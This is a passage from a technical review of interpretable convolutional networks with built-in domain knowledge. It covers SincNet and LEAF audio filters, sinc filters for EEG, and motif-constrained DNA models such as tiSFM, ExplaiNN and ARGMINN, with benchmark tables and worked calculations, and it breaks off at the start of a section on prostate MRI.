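SincNet's filters don't explain why the network attributed a particular sentence to a particular speaker, because every later layer is still opaque. A peak at 500 Hz shows that many filters cover frequencies around that value, but not how the network uses those frequencies or whether it would fail without them. SincNet therefore provides unit-level interpretability in one layer but almost no decision-level interpretability.

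### Testing SincNet on other sounds

Speech is an unusually favourable test for band-pass filters. Zeghidour, Teboul and colleagues (2021), in *LEAF*, compared several front ends, the parts of a network that turn a waveform into features, on eight kinds of task. All fed the same type of CNN. The table shows accuracy with fixed mel filters, with free filters that started close to the mel bands, with SincNet, and with their own front end, LEAF:

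| Task | Fixed mel | Free filters | SincNet | LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic scenes | 99.2% | 99.5% | 96.7% | 99.1% |
| Detecting birdsong | 78.6% | 80.9% | 78.0% | 81.4% |
| Emotion in speech | 49.1% | 57.1% | 44.2% | 57.8% |
| Identifying speakers | 31.9% | 25.3% | 43.5% | 33.1% |
| Musical instruments | 72.0% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Musical pitch | 91.5% | 91.3% | 83.8% | 92.0% |
| Spoken commands | 92.4% | 87.3% | 89.2% | 93.4% |
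| Identifying languages | 76.5% | 71.6% | 78.9% | 86.0% |
| Average | 73.9% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

SincNet was by far the best at identifying speakers, the task Ravanelli and Bengio designed it for. Across all eight tasks, however, it was no better on average than free filters, doing better on four tasks and worse on the other four. Its average was also slightly below that of mel filters, which are not trained.

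LEAF uses Gabor filters, which are also band-pass and also have two learned numbers each, a centre frequency η and a width σ:

φ(t) = e^(i2πηt) × e^(−t²/2σ²) / (√(2π) σ).

The first factor is a wave at the chosen frequency, and the second is a bell curve that fades it out on both sides. The frequency response is a bell curve too, so the filter needs no extra window to smooth its ends.

Most of LEAF's three-point advantage over fixed mel filters comes from its compression of loud and quiet sounds rather than from its filters. LEAF learns this compression, along with how to average the filter outputs over time. The compression divides the energy in each band by a running average of that band's recent energy and then takes a root, so a steady hum fades and a sudden sound stands out. When Zeghidour and colleagues gave the mel filters a version of this compression, their average score rose from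 73.9% to 76.4%. LEAF's filters also scored 76.4% with that version, but 74.6% with ordinary logarithms.

The same caution applies to SincNet's low average. On AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds, Zeghidour and colleagues kept the sinc filters but replaced SincNet's max-pooling with LEAF's averaging over time, and its normalisation with LEAF's compression. This raised its d-prime, a measure of how well the classes are separated, from 2.48 to 2.58. The free filters scored 2.57 and the fixed mel filters 2.61. Much of SincNet's disadvantage therefore came from its pooling and normalisation rather than its readable filters.

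In *EfficientLEAF*, Schlüter and Gutenbrunner (2022) questioned whether learned filters are useful at all for such tasks. They built a version of LEAF that matched the original's accuracy with 3% of the computation, then compared it with fixed mel filters on six tasks, using the same compression method and three runs each. The new version's average accuracy ranged from 0.4 points below the mel filters to 3.0 points above, and most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The original LEAF was 5.9 points ahead of the mel filters at identifying languages but 8.6 points behind at recognising emotions.

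Even the language result is doubtful, because the order reversed on a separate set of validation recordings, where the mel filters scored 79.8% and LEAF 74.2%. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner had also trained every front end with a better schedule of step sizes, which raised accuracy overall and narrowed LEAF's lead. They concluded that no front end had a clear advantage. Fixed mel filters were also more than 300 times as fast as the original LEAF.

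### Filters that stay near their starting points

Designers usually initialize learned filters to the mel bands. If training barely changes the filters, an engineer inspecting them mostly learns what the designer put in. Zeghidour and colleagues found that LEAF's filters stayed close to the mel scale on AudioSet, and took this as a sign that the mel scale is a strong starting point.

Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, tested that explanation by starting LEAF's filters in four ways. Two followed the mel and bark scales of human hearing, one spaced the filters evenly, and one placed them at random. The two tasks were detecting when someone is speaking in a noisy recording and identifying 397 species of bird from their calls, which mostly lie at higher frequencies than speech.

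To measure how far each filter moved, they treated its frequency response as a probability distribution and compared it with the filter's initial response. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two is 0 if the filter hasn't changed and 1 if the responses don't overlap. The table shows the average distance and the final F1 scores, which combine the share of speech segments a network finds with the share of its detections that are right.

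| Starting point | Distance, speech detection | F1, speech detection | Distance, birds | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spacing | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 73.4% |
| Mel | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 71.8% |
| Bark | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 71.6% |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 71.5% |

In speech detection, the filters hardly moved from any of the first three starting points. Because these starting points differ, the lack of movement isn't evidence that the filters were already in the best arrangement. The random filters moved more but still ended with the lowest score. On bird calls the filters moved further, yet most sets kept their overall arrangement. Even spacing gave the best results on both tasks, but training didn't move the mel filters to even spacing. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the training procedure. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner found no easy remedy, since using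 larger training steps for the filters moved them but reduced accuracy.

The small filter movements still improved speech detection. When Anderson and colleagues froze the mel filters and let the rest of LEAF learn, the score was 0.826, compared with 0.858 when the filters could also learn. A network can therefore benefit from adjusting its filters even if the adjustment is too small, or too dependent on the starting point, to reveal which frequencies matter.

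These results weaken, but don't overturn, Ravanelli and Bengio's interpretation of the peaks. They started SincNet from mel bands and compared the trained filters with a free network's, not with the starting bands. But mel bands are smoothly spaced, so three separate peaks are hard to explain unless the filters moved during training, and the gap in the noisy band must have come from training. Training several SincNets from different starting points would show whether the peaks near the formants always reappear.

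In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained SincNet with different initial filter frequencies, using AudioSet rather than a speaker identification task. When the filters started at random frequencies, their final frequencies largely overlapped with the initial ones. The authors also tried self-supervised training, in which the network learned from unlabelled recordings by recognising which clips came from the same one. They then froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs to recognise spoken commands. SincNet scored 61.6% when its filters started at mel frequencies and about 64% when they started at random ones, against 61.2% for fixed mel filters. The variation between runs was two to four points, so the advantage of a random start is uncertain, but these results don't support the idea that knowledge of human hearing always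 improves accuracy.

### Free convolutions in large speech models

The largest speech models learn mainly from recordings without transcripts. One example, wav2vec 2.0, passes the waveform through seven layers of convolutions with free filters and then through a transformer, which relates different moments of the recording to one another. The transformer contains most of the model's parameters and could be responsible for its success, so that success does not establish that free filters are better once there is enough data.

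Vieting, Schlüter and Ney (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of the wav2vec 2.0 Feature Extractor*, tested the convolutions separately from the transformer. They removed the last convolutional layer, put the rest in front of a different speech recogniser, and trained the whole system on 960 hours of transcribed LibriSpeech recordings. It got 7.5% of words wrong on the harder test recordings, compared with 7.2% for a mel filter bank. On the easier ones, both got 3.3% wrong. Starting with convolutions pre-trained on unlabelled speech didn't help. Vieting and colleagues suspect that this pre-training mainly benefits the transformer.

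Many of these free filters are hard to interpret. In the first layer, about 14% respond most strongly at 0 Hz and another 10% at 8,000 Hz, the two ends of the range, and several pass more than one band. The filters from the pre-trained model look much the same, so training free filters on a very large amount of data doesn't necessarily make them clean band-pass filters.

Another free front end in the same study did learn mostly band-pass filters, with wider bands at higher frequencies, as in human hearing. To find out whether its other filters mattered, Vieting and colleagues set some of the 150 filters to zero in the trained system. Removing the 20 with the least distinct bands changed the word error rate by less than 0.1 points, while removing the five with the sharpest bands clearly increased it. The network therefore relied mostly on band-pass filters, although it was free to use other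 shapes. This is better evidence for SincNet's assumption than SincNet's own filters, which have to be band-pass.

A later study from the same group suggests that the constraint makes little difference with this much speech. *Unified Learnable 2D Convolutional Feature Extraction for ASR* (Vieting, Hilmes and colleagues, 2025) again used 960 hours of training speech and compared three versions of a first layer. One had fixed band-pass filters modelled on the ear, another started from those filters and could change them freely during training, and the third started from random weights. All three got 5.9% of words wrong on the harder test recordings. An ordinary mel filter bank was slightly better, at 5.6%.

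As of 2025, free filters hadn't made hand-made features obsolete, even in recognisers trained on nearly a thousand hours of speech. Neither of these two studies tested sinc filters, and the 2025 study left out full pre-trained models because they need too much computing power. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (2025) also treats small learnable front ends and large pre-trained models as separate approaches, and repeats the criticism that LEAF's filters hardly change during training. Measuring how readable filters affect a large model's accuracy would require pre-training two copies of it that differ only in the first layer. The evidence for SincNet's advantage comes from much smaller speech collections.

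### Sinc filters for brain recordings

Data are also scarce in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A person can imagine moving a hand or foot only a limited number of times in a session, so software that recognises these imagined movements has few examples to learn from. As with speech, researchers already know that certain frequency bands matter.

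Bria, Marrocco and Tortorella (2021), in *Sinc-based convolutional neural networks for EEG-BCI-based motor imagery classification*, put sinc filters into EEGNet, a small CNN for EEG. When they trained a separate network for each of nine people, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 70.6%. When they trained on eight people and tested on the ninth, accuracy was 59.0% with sinc filters and 58.8% without. The gain was larger with less training data, as in the speaker results. But Bria and colleagues also used 32 first-layer filters instead of EEGNet's eight and changed the normalisation and activation functions, so the sinc filters may not have caused the gain.

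Wilson, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Riemannian Networks for End-to-End EEG Decoding*, ran a closer comparison, in which two networks differed only in whether their first-layer filters were sinc or free. After filtering, both networks calculate how the signals from different electrodes vary together and classify the movement from that. The researchers tried one to eight filters and three random starts. These are the average accuracies on validation data:

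| Arrangement | Sinc filters | Free filters |
|---|---|---|
| All electrodes share the same filters | 91.3% | 88.3% |
| Each electrode has its own filters | 93.2% | 94.6% |

The constraint improved accuracy when the electrodes shared filters and reduced it when they didn't. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the number of parameters, because with separate filters the free network has to learn far more weights from the same few examples. Tuning doesn't explain why the free filters did better either, since Wilson and colleagues had chosen the training settings with a sinc version of the network.

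One possible reason is that some electrodes need a filter that a sinc function can't produce. Many of the free filters passed two or more separate bands, especially when each electrode had its own. In one person's network, one electrode's filter passed both the alpha and beta range (roughly 8 to 35 Hz) and the high-gamma range (roughly 65 to 90 Hz), which are both known to be involved in movement. Multi-band filters may therefore capture useful information in EEG, although Ravanelli and Bengio had treated them as a sign of poor learning in speech. Wilson and colleagues found only a correlation between such filters and accuracy, and did not test whether removing the extra bands would make the network worse.

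## DNA networks built around protein-binding patterns

SincNet's frequency bands make only one layer of a speech network interpretable. DNA researchers have tried to make more of the network interpretable. They often know which patterns the first layer should detect, and they know something about how cells combine those patterns.

### Motifs as filters

DNA is a long chain built from four kinds of chemical unit, written A, C, G and T. Almost all of an animal's cells carry the same DNA but use different genes. Which genes a cell uses depends largely on transcription factors, proteins that bind to short DNA patterns called motifs and make nearby genes more or less active.

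A transcription factor tolerates some variation in its motif. Biologists therefore describe the motif with a position weight matrix, a table that gives a score to each letter at each position. A common score is the base-2 logarithm of a ratio: how often the letter occurs at that position in the protein's binding sites, divided by how often it would occur by chance. Suppose a protein prefers GATA, with the preferred letter in 70% of binding sites and each of the other letters in 10%. If chance is 25%, the scores are log₂(0.7/0.25) = 1.5 and log₂(0.1/0.25) = −1.3:

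| Letter | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.3 | 1.5 | −1.3 | 1.5 |
| C | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| G | 1.5 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| T | −1.3 | −1.3 | 1.5 | −1.3 |

To score a piece of DNA, one looks up each letter and adds the results. The sequence CGATAA contains three pieces of four letters:

- CGAT: −1.3 − 1.3 − 1.3 − 1.3 = −5.2
- GATA: 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6.0
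- ATAA: −1.3 − 1.3 − 1.3 + 1.5 = −2.4

The protein is most likely to bind at the second piece.

A convolutional filter performs the same calculation. The network receives DNA as a grid with four rows, one per letter, and each column has a 1 in the row of its letter and 0 in the others. When the filter multiplies its weights by this grid, the zeros remove every weight except those for the letters present. A position weight matrix can therefore be used directly as a filter.

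The matrix assumes that each position contributes to binding independently of the others. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that this is a good approximation. If so, restricting first-layer filters to motifs should add little approximation error, at least for single binding sites.

### Why ordinary filters rarely match whole motifs

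The filters of an ordinary CNN can represent motifs, but training doesn't require any of them to match one. One filter might detect GA and another TA, and the second layer could detect GA followed directly by TA. The network would then recognise GATA without a GATA filter.

In their review of the field, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) conclude that unconstrained first-layer filters don't reliably learn motifs. Stable motifs appear only when the network's design strongly favours them, for example through wide pooling. Wide pooling probably helps because it discards exact positions. Without these, the second layer can't assemble a motif such as GATA from separate detections of GA and TA, so the first layer has to detect the whole motif.

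Tseng and colleagues trained an ordinary CNN on simulated DNA to detect the binding motif of the protein SPI1. The network spread the motif over four filters, none of which closely matched the true pattern. It was 88% accurate on ordinary test sequences, but its reliance on fragments made it vulnerable to misleading sequences. Accuracy fell to 55% on sequences designed to activate the filters strongly without containing the motif, and to 48% on sequences that contained the motif along with pieces that suppressed the filters.

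### A network of known motifs

*An intrinsically interpretable neural network architecture for sequence-to-function learning* (Balcı, Ebeid and colleagues, 2023) avoided the problem by starting with motifs that biologists had already measured. Its network, tiSFM, reads 300 letters of DNA and predicts how open that region is in each of eight lineages of mouse immune cells, such as B cells and T cells, relative to the region's own average. Cells pack much of their DNA tightly, and transcription factors can more easily reach the regions that are open. The data cover 512,596 such regions in 81 cell types, which the researchers grouped into the eight lineages.

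The first layer contains 862 filters copied from a database of mouse motifs. For each motif, the network learns a scale a and an offset b, which turn a match score s into a value between 0 and 1:

x = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)).

With a = 1 and b = −3, the GATA match's score of 6 becomes 0.95, while the ATAA match's score becomes 0.005. By learning a and b, the network learns how good a match has to be to count.

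The next step reduces the values along the sequence to one number per motif, using a weighted average. The weight of the value x_l at position l is

w_l = e^(αx_l) / Σ_k e^(αx_k),

where training sets α separately for each motif. If α is 0, all positions count equally and the result is the plain average. If α is very large, only the best match counts. Take a sequence with four positions and one good match, with values of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3 and the maximum is 0.9. A second good match raises the average to 0.5 but leaves the maximum at 0.9. A biologist can therefore learn from α whether extra copies of a motif matter.

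An interaction layer then multiplies each motif's value by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on all the other motifs:

x_i × σ(Σ_j A_ij x_j),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the first layer. A positive A_ij means that motif j strengthens the effect of motif i, and a negative one means that it weakens it. Finally, a linear layer gives each motif a weight for each lineage and adds up the results. A penalty sets many of these weights to zero, which didn't make the network less accurate.

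Much of the trained network agrees with established biology. For B cells, its largest weights include those for Pax5 and Ebf1, two proteins known to commit cells to that lineage. Balcı and colleagues trained the network ten times on different parts of the data, and both motifs ranked among the ten most important every time. The values of α also make sense, because motifs with less specific patterns tended towards averaging, as expected of proteins that bind weakly and need several sites.

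However, the weights identify motifs rather than proteins. For blood stem cells, the network favoured the motif for Hoxc9, a protein with no established role in those cells. Hoxa9 does have one, and its motif is almost the same, so Balcı and colleagues think Hoxa9 is probably the protein involved. The motifs the network selected for T cells also varied more between training runs.

The "totally interpretable" in tiSFM's name is an exaggeration in one respect. Each entry in the interaction table has a clear meaning, but there are 862 × 862 of them (about 743,000), too many for anyone to read. They make up most of the network's parameters. Balcı and colleagues summarised the table by adding up how strongly each motif influences the others. The motif for Ctcf, a protein that helps to fold DNA in most kinds of cell, ranked first, although it was not a top motif for any lineage.

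### How strong the comparison was

The baseline was AI-TAC, an ordinary CNN with three convolutional and three fully connected layers that its designers had optimised for the same immune-cell data. tiSFM was more accurate in all eight lineages, although it has only 1,037,112 parameters to AI-TAC's 2,974,908. It was also more accurate than AI-TAC when the researchers kept its filters fixed at the database motifs. Letting training adjust the filters improved accuracy, and 92% of them still resembled their original motif more than any other.

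None of the networks predicted openness very well. On average, they explained about 20% of its variation (an R² of about 0.2). Either the measurements are noisy or much of what determines openness lies outside the 300 letters. In both cases the input leaves the answer uncertain, and Semenova and colleagues expect simple models to do as well as complex ones under such uncertainty.

The baseline, AI-TAC, was also at a disadvantage. Its designers had optimised it to predict patterns across 81 cell types, using a different measure of error, and Balcı and colleagues retrained it on their own task without redesigning it. More importantly, the 862 motifs come from other experiments, so tiSFM included information that AI-TAC lacked. Giving AI-TAC the same motifs in its first layer would have shown whether tiSFM's advantage came from its readable structure or from the extra data.

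The researchers assigned regions to training and test sets at random. Nagai and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate accuracy, because similar sequences occur in many parts of the genome and can end up in both sets. The problem affects both networks, but not necessarily equally.

tiSFM gives up two things in return for its readability. It may miss motifs that aren't in the database, although adjusting the filters reduces this risk. It also can't represent the distance between two motifs, because it pools over the whole sequence before it considers interactions. Balcı and colleagues tried to fix this by letting positions interact before pooling. The final weights then pointed less often to known regulators and varied more between training runs. Here, making the network more flexible clearly made it less interpretable.

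### Adding up independent motifs

Novakovsky, Fornes and colleagues (2023), in *ExplaiNN*, chose a simpler structure that learns its motifs from the data. ExplaiNN consists of many tiny networks, called units. Each unit has a single filter 19 letters wide, followed by pooling and two small fully connected layers that turn the filter's responses into one number, u. The prediction for a task is a weighted sum,

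w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + w_n u_n + a constant.

A scientist can compare each filter with a database to see which protein it matches, then read how much its unit adds to the prediction. Each unit uses only its own filter, so training can't split a motif between two filters and combine the parts later.

Novakovsky and colleagues first tested ExplaiNN on predicting which of 50 transcription factors bind to a given stretch of open DNA. Its accuracy stopped improving at about 100 units. At that size, it was more accurate than three ordinary CNNs, including one with three convolutional layers. It was nearly as accurate as DanQ, a larger network that also has recurrent layers, which process a sequence step by step.

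On the immune-cell data, this time with all 81 cell types, ExplaiNN's average correlation with the measurements was within 1% to 2% of AI-TAC's. AI-TAC also predicted more individual regions well. This is a harder test than the one tiSFM passed, because Novakovsky and colleagues used AI-TAC on the task it was built for.

ExplaiNN predicted the activity of fruit fly enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of genes, clearly less accurately than DeepSTARR, a CNN designed for these data. For enhancers involved in development, ExplaiNN's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the measurements, compared with 0.68 for DeepSTARR. For enhancers of genes that all cells use, the correlations were 0.71 for ExplaiNN and 0.74 for DeepSTARR.

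The researchers traced this loss to the constraint. They placed one motif in the middle of random DNA and moved another along the sequence. DeepSTARR's prediction rose when the two motifs were close together. ExplaiNN's prediction hardly changed, much as when they moved a meaningless five-letter string instead. ExplaiNN's units can't exchange information, so it can't learn that two different motifs work better side by side. It could learn this for two copies of the same motif, because one unit detects both.

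An additive network could therefore match complex ones at predicting protein binding and nearly match them on DNA openness, but not on enhancers. Novakovsky and colleagues suggest that interactions between motifs may be rare in most of their data, or too specific to individual enhancers for any network to learn. They recommend training both kinds of network and using the additive one, which is easier to interpret, unless the complex one is much more accurate.

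They also filled the filters with known motifs and froze them, as Balcı and colleagues had done. On the immune-cell data, these versions were much less accurate than AI-TAC, even with 1,492 motifs, which is the opposite of the tiSFM result. The two teams used different motif databases and versions of the task, and tiSFM can also adjust its matching, pooling and interactions while its filters stay frozen. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences, so it is unclear whether known motifs alone are enough for this task.

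Unfreezing the filters brought ExplaiNN's accuracy close to AI-TAC's, but more than 35% of them changed so much that they no longer matched their starting motifs. One filter began as the motif of TFAP2C and ended as that of EBF1, a protein important in B cells, so its original label was wrong after training. Scientists therefore have to identify the filters again once training is finished. Learned speech filters often have the opposite problem of staying too close to their starting points to reveal much.

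In another experiment, Novakovsky and colleagues replaced the units with 350 DanQ networks, each trained in advance to predict the binding of one protein. This made it possible to distinguish proteins with nearly identical motifs, such as Irf4 and Irf8. Two versions reached correlations of 0.335 and 0.343, compared with 0.360 for AI-TAC. A scientist can see how much each protein contributes, but not how its DanQ network recognises a binding site.

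### Allowing one motif per filter

Tseng and colleagues designed ARGMINN to learn both new motifs and the rules for combining them. The network has a single convolutional layer and a penalty that discourages filters from learning the same motif.

At each position, the program finds the filter with the strongest response. For every other filter that responds to overlapping letters, it multiplies three numbers: that filter's response, the sum of its absolute weights in the overlap, and the same sum for the strongest filter. The penalty is the total of these products. Another penalty pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

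Suppose one filter detects GATA and another detects ATAA, with a weight of 1 for each preferred letter and 0 for the others. Both respond to the sequence GATAA, where they overlap in three letters, so each filter's weights in the overlap add up to 3. The ATAA filter's response is 4, so this overlap adds 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 to the penalty. If the ATAA filter gave weight only to its last letter, its weights in the overlap would add up to 0, and this part of the penalty would be 0 too. The penalty is lowest when a single filter detects the whole motif.

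Tseng and colleagues measured how many filters matched each known motif and how closely the best one matched it. The second number in each cell is the similarity score, which is higher for a closer match:

| Motif | Ordinary CNN | ExplaiNN | ARGMINN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPI1, simulated data | 4 filters, 1.6 | 2 filters, 4.9 | 1 filter, 10.9 |
| Left half of REST, simulated data | 1 filter, 0.4 | 1 filter, 1.8 | 1 filter, 13.7 |
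| CTCF, human liver cells | 4 filters, 6.8 | 3 filters, 15.9 | 2 filters, 22.0 |

The penalty worked, though not perfectly, since two filters still detected CTCF in the real data.

After the filters, ARGMINN uses a series of attention layers, which give each position in the sequence a weight. Every layer works directly from the filters' responses, so a high weight points to a particular motif at a particular place. Successive layers can combine more motifs and account for the distance between them. But a small ordinary network processes each layer's result, so although a person can see which motifs ARGMINN used, they can't simply read how it combined them.

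The added flexibility matters for some rules. Suppose that each sequence contains two of four motifs, A, B, C and D, and that a protein binds only if the pair is A with B or C with D. In ExplaiNN, the motifs add fixed amounts a, b, c and d to the score. To predict binding correctly, the scores for both binding pairs must reach some threshold t:

a + b ≥ t and c + d ≥ t, so a + b + c + d ≥ 2t.

But A with C and B with D must stay below the threshold:

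a + c < t and b + d < t, so a + b + c + d < 2t.

They can't both be true, so no choice of weights works. The protein REST poses a similar problem, because its motif has two halves that must occur in the right order and orientation. On simulated sequences that tested this rule, ARGMINN was 90.9% accurate and ExplaiNN 73.4%.

ARGMINN was more accurate than its baselines on simulated data in which only motifs carried information. On real data, it was competitive with the ordinary networks but no better. Tseng and colleagues accept that interpretable models may lose a little accuracy. They suggest that a network focused on motifs makes less use of other clues in real DNA, such as the proportion of G and C in a region, which help an ordinary network predict binding but reveal little about how genes are controlled.

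Ignoring these clues can help with new kinds of data. All three networks were trained on sequences in which half the background letters were G or C, then tested on sequences where that proportion ranged from 5% to 95%. ARGMINN's performance dropped the least.

### Varying the weight on prior knowledge

ARGMINN's accuracy changed little when Tseng and colleagues varied the strength of its penalties over several orders of magnitude. An earlier study examined a similar setting more systematically. Zhang, Gou and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Architecture Search for Joint Optimization of Predictive Power and Biological Knowledge*, built BioNAS, a program that searches for a good network design. It chooses the design with the lowest value of

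L + λK,

where L is the network's error on validation data and K measures how much its filters differ from a known motif. To calculate K, the program turns each filter into a table of letter probabilities, slides the known motif along it, and takes the smallest difference it finds in any filter. The number λ sets the weight given to prior knowledge.

The test used 10,000 simulated DNA sequences that contained the motif of the protein MYC and 10,000 that didn't. Zhang, Gou and colleagues defined 216 designs, trained each one 20 times, and ran the search 100 times for each of seven values of λ:

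| Weight λ | Accuracy of the chosen designs | Match with the known motif |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | High | Poor |
| 0.1 and 1 | High | Good |
| 10, 100 and 1,000 | Lower | Good |

Between 0.001 and 1, the weight had little or no effect on accuracy, while the match with the motif improved greatly.

A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the search has three designs to choose from:

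| Design | L | K | Total, λ = 0.001 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.162 | 0.36 | 0.162 | 0.522 | 3.76 |
| B | 0.163 | 0.12 | 0.163 | 0.283 | 1.36 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.05 | 0.300 | 0.350 | 0.80 |

With λ = 0.001, the search selects A. With λ = 1, it selects B, which is far more interpretable and almost as accurate. With λ = 10, accuracy drops a lot and the filters improve only slightly. The value 1 has no special meaning, because the effect of λ depends on the units of L and K.

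The experiment is good evidence that designs of similar accuracy can differ greatly in readability, consistent with the Rashomon argument. It is weaker evidence about how much a constraint during training reduces accuracy, because BioNAS uses λ only to choose between designs. Each network trains in the usual way, with no reward for matching the motif. The best design for prediction tended to have filters 14 letters wide, and the best for readability had filters 20 letters wide, which have more room for a complete motif. The task was also very easy, with a single motif that the researchers had put into the data themselves.

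A second experiment was closer to scientific practice: the simulated DNA contained motifs for three proteins, but the search was given only two of them. Zhang, Gou and colleagues compared 100 networks that used the chosen designs with 100 others that had the same range of validation errors. The networks with the chosen designs also recovered the third motif better. Choosing a design for its agreement with existing knowledge can help scientists discover something new without reducing accuracy, at least when the unknown motif is similar in kind to the known ones.

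### Predicting how cells edit RNA

When a cell uses a gene, it first copies the DNA into RNA. It then splices the RNA, cutting out some parts and joining the rest, which are called exons. Cells sometimes skip an exon, and the letters inside the exon help determine whether they do.

Liao, Sudarshan and Regev (2023), in *Deciphering RNA splicing logic with interpretable machine learning*, designed their dataset for interpretation. They built more than 300,000 small artificial genes that differed only in 70 random letters in the middle exon, put the genes into human cells, and measured how often the cells kept the exon. Natural exons also differ in their surroundings, which affect splicing, but here any systematic difference in how often the exon was kept had to come from the 70 letters.

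Their network has one group of filters for keeping the exon and another for skipping it. Each group contains 20 filters that are six letters wide, about the length of known splicing motifs, and eight that are 30 letters wide. The wide filters also receive a prediction of how the RNA folds. Each filter produces a strength that can't be negative and that may depend on its position in the exon. The prediction is

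share of copies that keep the exon = T(total keeping strength − total skipping strength),

where T is a learned curve that turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. T is a small neural network, but it has only one input, so anyone can plot it. For each exon, Liao and colleagues draw the strengths as two stacks of bars, and the difference in height determines the prediction. This gives the network much more decision-level interpretability than a readable first layer alone.

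Liao and colleagues report that their network was about as accurate as a recurrent network and a transformer. Both baselines were standard designs, while they built and tuned their own network for this task. The result shows that a readable network can match common opaque ones here, but an opaque network designed for the task might still do better. With one correction per data set, their network also predicted splicing well in other laboratories' experiments, which used natural exons.

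Two of the wide filters detected features that the researchers didn't recognise from earlier work on splicing. One responded to short hairpins, where the RNA folds back and pairs with itself, and the other to long stretches with few Gs. The network predicts that both make cells skip the exon.

Liao and colleagues tested the hairpin in living cells. They changed one letter so that the two sides of the hairpin no longer matched, and the cells kept the exon much more often. Changing a letter on the other side instead had the same effect. With both changes, the sides matched again, and the cells went back to skipping the exon. The test gave the same results in four more exons. To test the other feature, they replaced a single C with a G in four exons, and each time the cells kept the exon more often.

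Few studies of interpretable CNNs test their interpretation this strongly. The researchers used it to predict the results of experiments nobody had done, and the predictions were right. They also found both features again when they retrained the network from different random weights and on different parts of the data.

### When data are scarce

Most of these networks were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples, but medical data sets are often far smaller. *Inherently interpretable position-aware convolutional motif kernel networks for biological sequencing data* (Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer, 2023) presents a network designed for small data sets. The network compares a sequence with learned motifs, each tied to a position. The similarity is highest when the same pattern occurs at the same place, and falls gradually as the pattern changes or moves. Only linear layers follow, so a doctor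 can trace a prediction back to particular motifs and positions.

In a test with 1,000 artificial sequences, the network recovered the two motifs the researchers inserted and their positions. Ditz and colleagues also used it to predict HIV drug resistance from the virus's proteins, and they report accuracy similar to that of the best existing methods. The constraint may have helped by reducing estimation error, but comparing the network with an ordinary CNN on different amounts of data would provide better evidence.

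### Large genomic models

The largest DNA models are very different from these networks. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, learns from many types of experiment and cell at the same time, as other models of its kind do. It reads up to a million letters at once, compared with 300 for tiSFM. Long inputs are useful because an enhancer can affect a gene far away. Balcı and colleagues point out that an earlier model predicted gene activity better when its designers extended its reach from 40,000 to 200,000 letters. In its present form, ExplaiNN can't handle tasks that need such long sequences.

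There is little direct evidence of how much accuracy a scientist would give up by choosing a readable network over one of these models. Balcı, Novakovsky, Tseng and their colleagues compared the accuracy of their networks with that of models much smaller than these. Tseng and colleagues did use one large model, Borzoi, but to test what ARGMINN had learned from liver cells. They inserted ARGMINN's motifs into inactive DNA, following the spacing rules it had learned, and Borzoi predicted that the new sequences would be about as open as natural ones. This prediction from an independent model supports the rules, but it is no substitute for a laboratory test.

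*Early feature extraction drives model performance in high-resolution chromatin accessibility prediction* compares several kinds of network that predict how open DNA is. Giving them all the same modern convolutional blocks at the start improved each one and made their accuracy similar, whether the later layers were convolutional, recurrent or a transformer. The success of large models therefore does not show that accuracy requires complexity after the first layers. This agrees with the tiSFM result that good first-layer filters matter most. However, the blocks come from ConvNeXt, an image network, and they are not designed to match motifs.

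Nagai and colleagues likewise find that comparisons between designs rarely produce a clear winner. Many small improvements usually account for the differences, and in some settings a well-tuned CNN matches a transformer. They also warn that tuning some models more than others can confound the results.

Their main concern is that accuracy on held-out DNA is a poor measure of whether a model has learned how genes are controlled. Natural genomes contain only a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so a model can learn rough statistical patterns that work well on them and still be wrong about a mutation it has never seen. Training on many cell types at once can hide another weakness, because features that all cells share may dominate while the model neglects those that distinguish cell types. Explaining such a model afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because explanations that rely on altering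 the DNA are unreliable if the model's predictions for altered DNA are unreliable.

Nagai and colleagues consider building more biology into the networks a possible but limited approach, because biologists don't know enough of the mechanisms. Biologists understand motifs best and are much less certain about the rules for combining them. Nagai and colleagues think it more promising to train models on experiments that deliberately change DNA and measure the effect, much as Liao and colleagues did with random exons. They note that laboratories can currently make such changes densely only at one or a few places in the genome.

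## Medical imaging networks built around clinical rules

Radiologists follow written rules about which signs matter in a scan and how much weight to give them. Several teams have built this knowledge into CNNs, much as biologists have built in motifs. One of the more direct tests, on prostate scans, did not show that doing so makes a network more accurate.

### Reading prostate scans by zone

A prostate MRI examination produces several series of images. T2-weighted images show the anatomy, diffusion images show how freely water moves through the tissue, and contrast images show how the tissue takes up an injected dye. Under PI-RADS, a standard for reading these scans, radiologists rely mainly on the diffusion images in the peripheral zone of the prostate and turn to the contrast images when the diffusion images are inconclusive. In the transition zone, they rely mainly on the T2-weighted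 images and use the diffusion images as secondary evidence.

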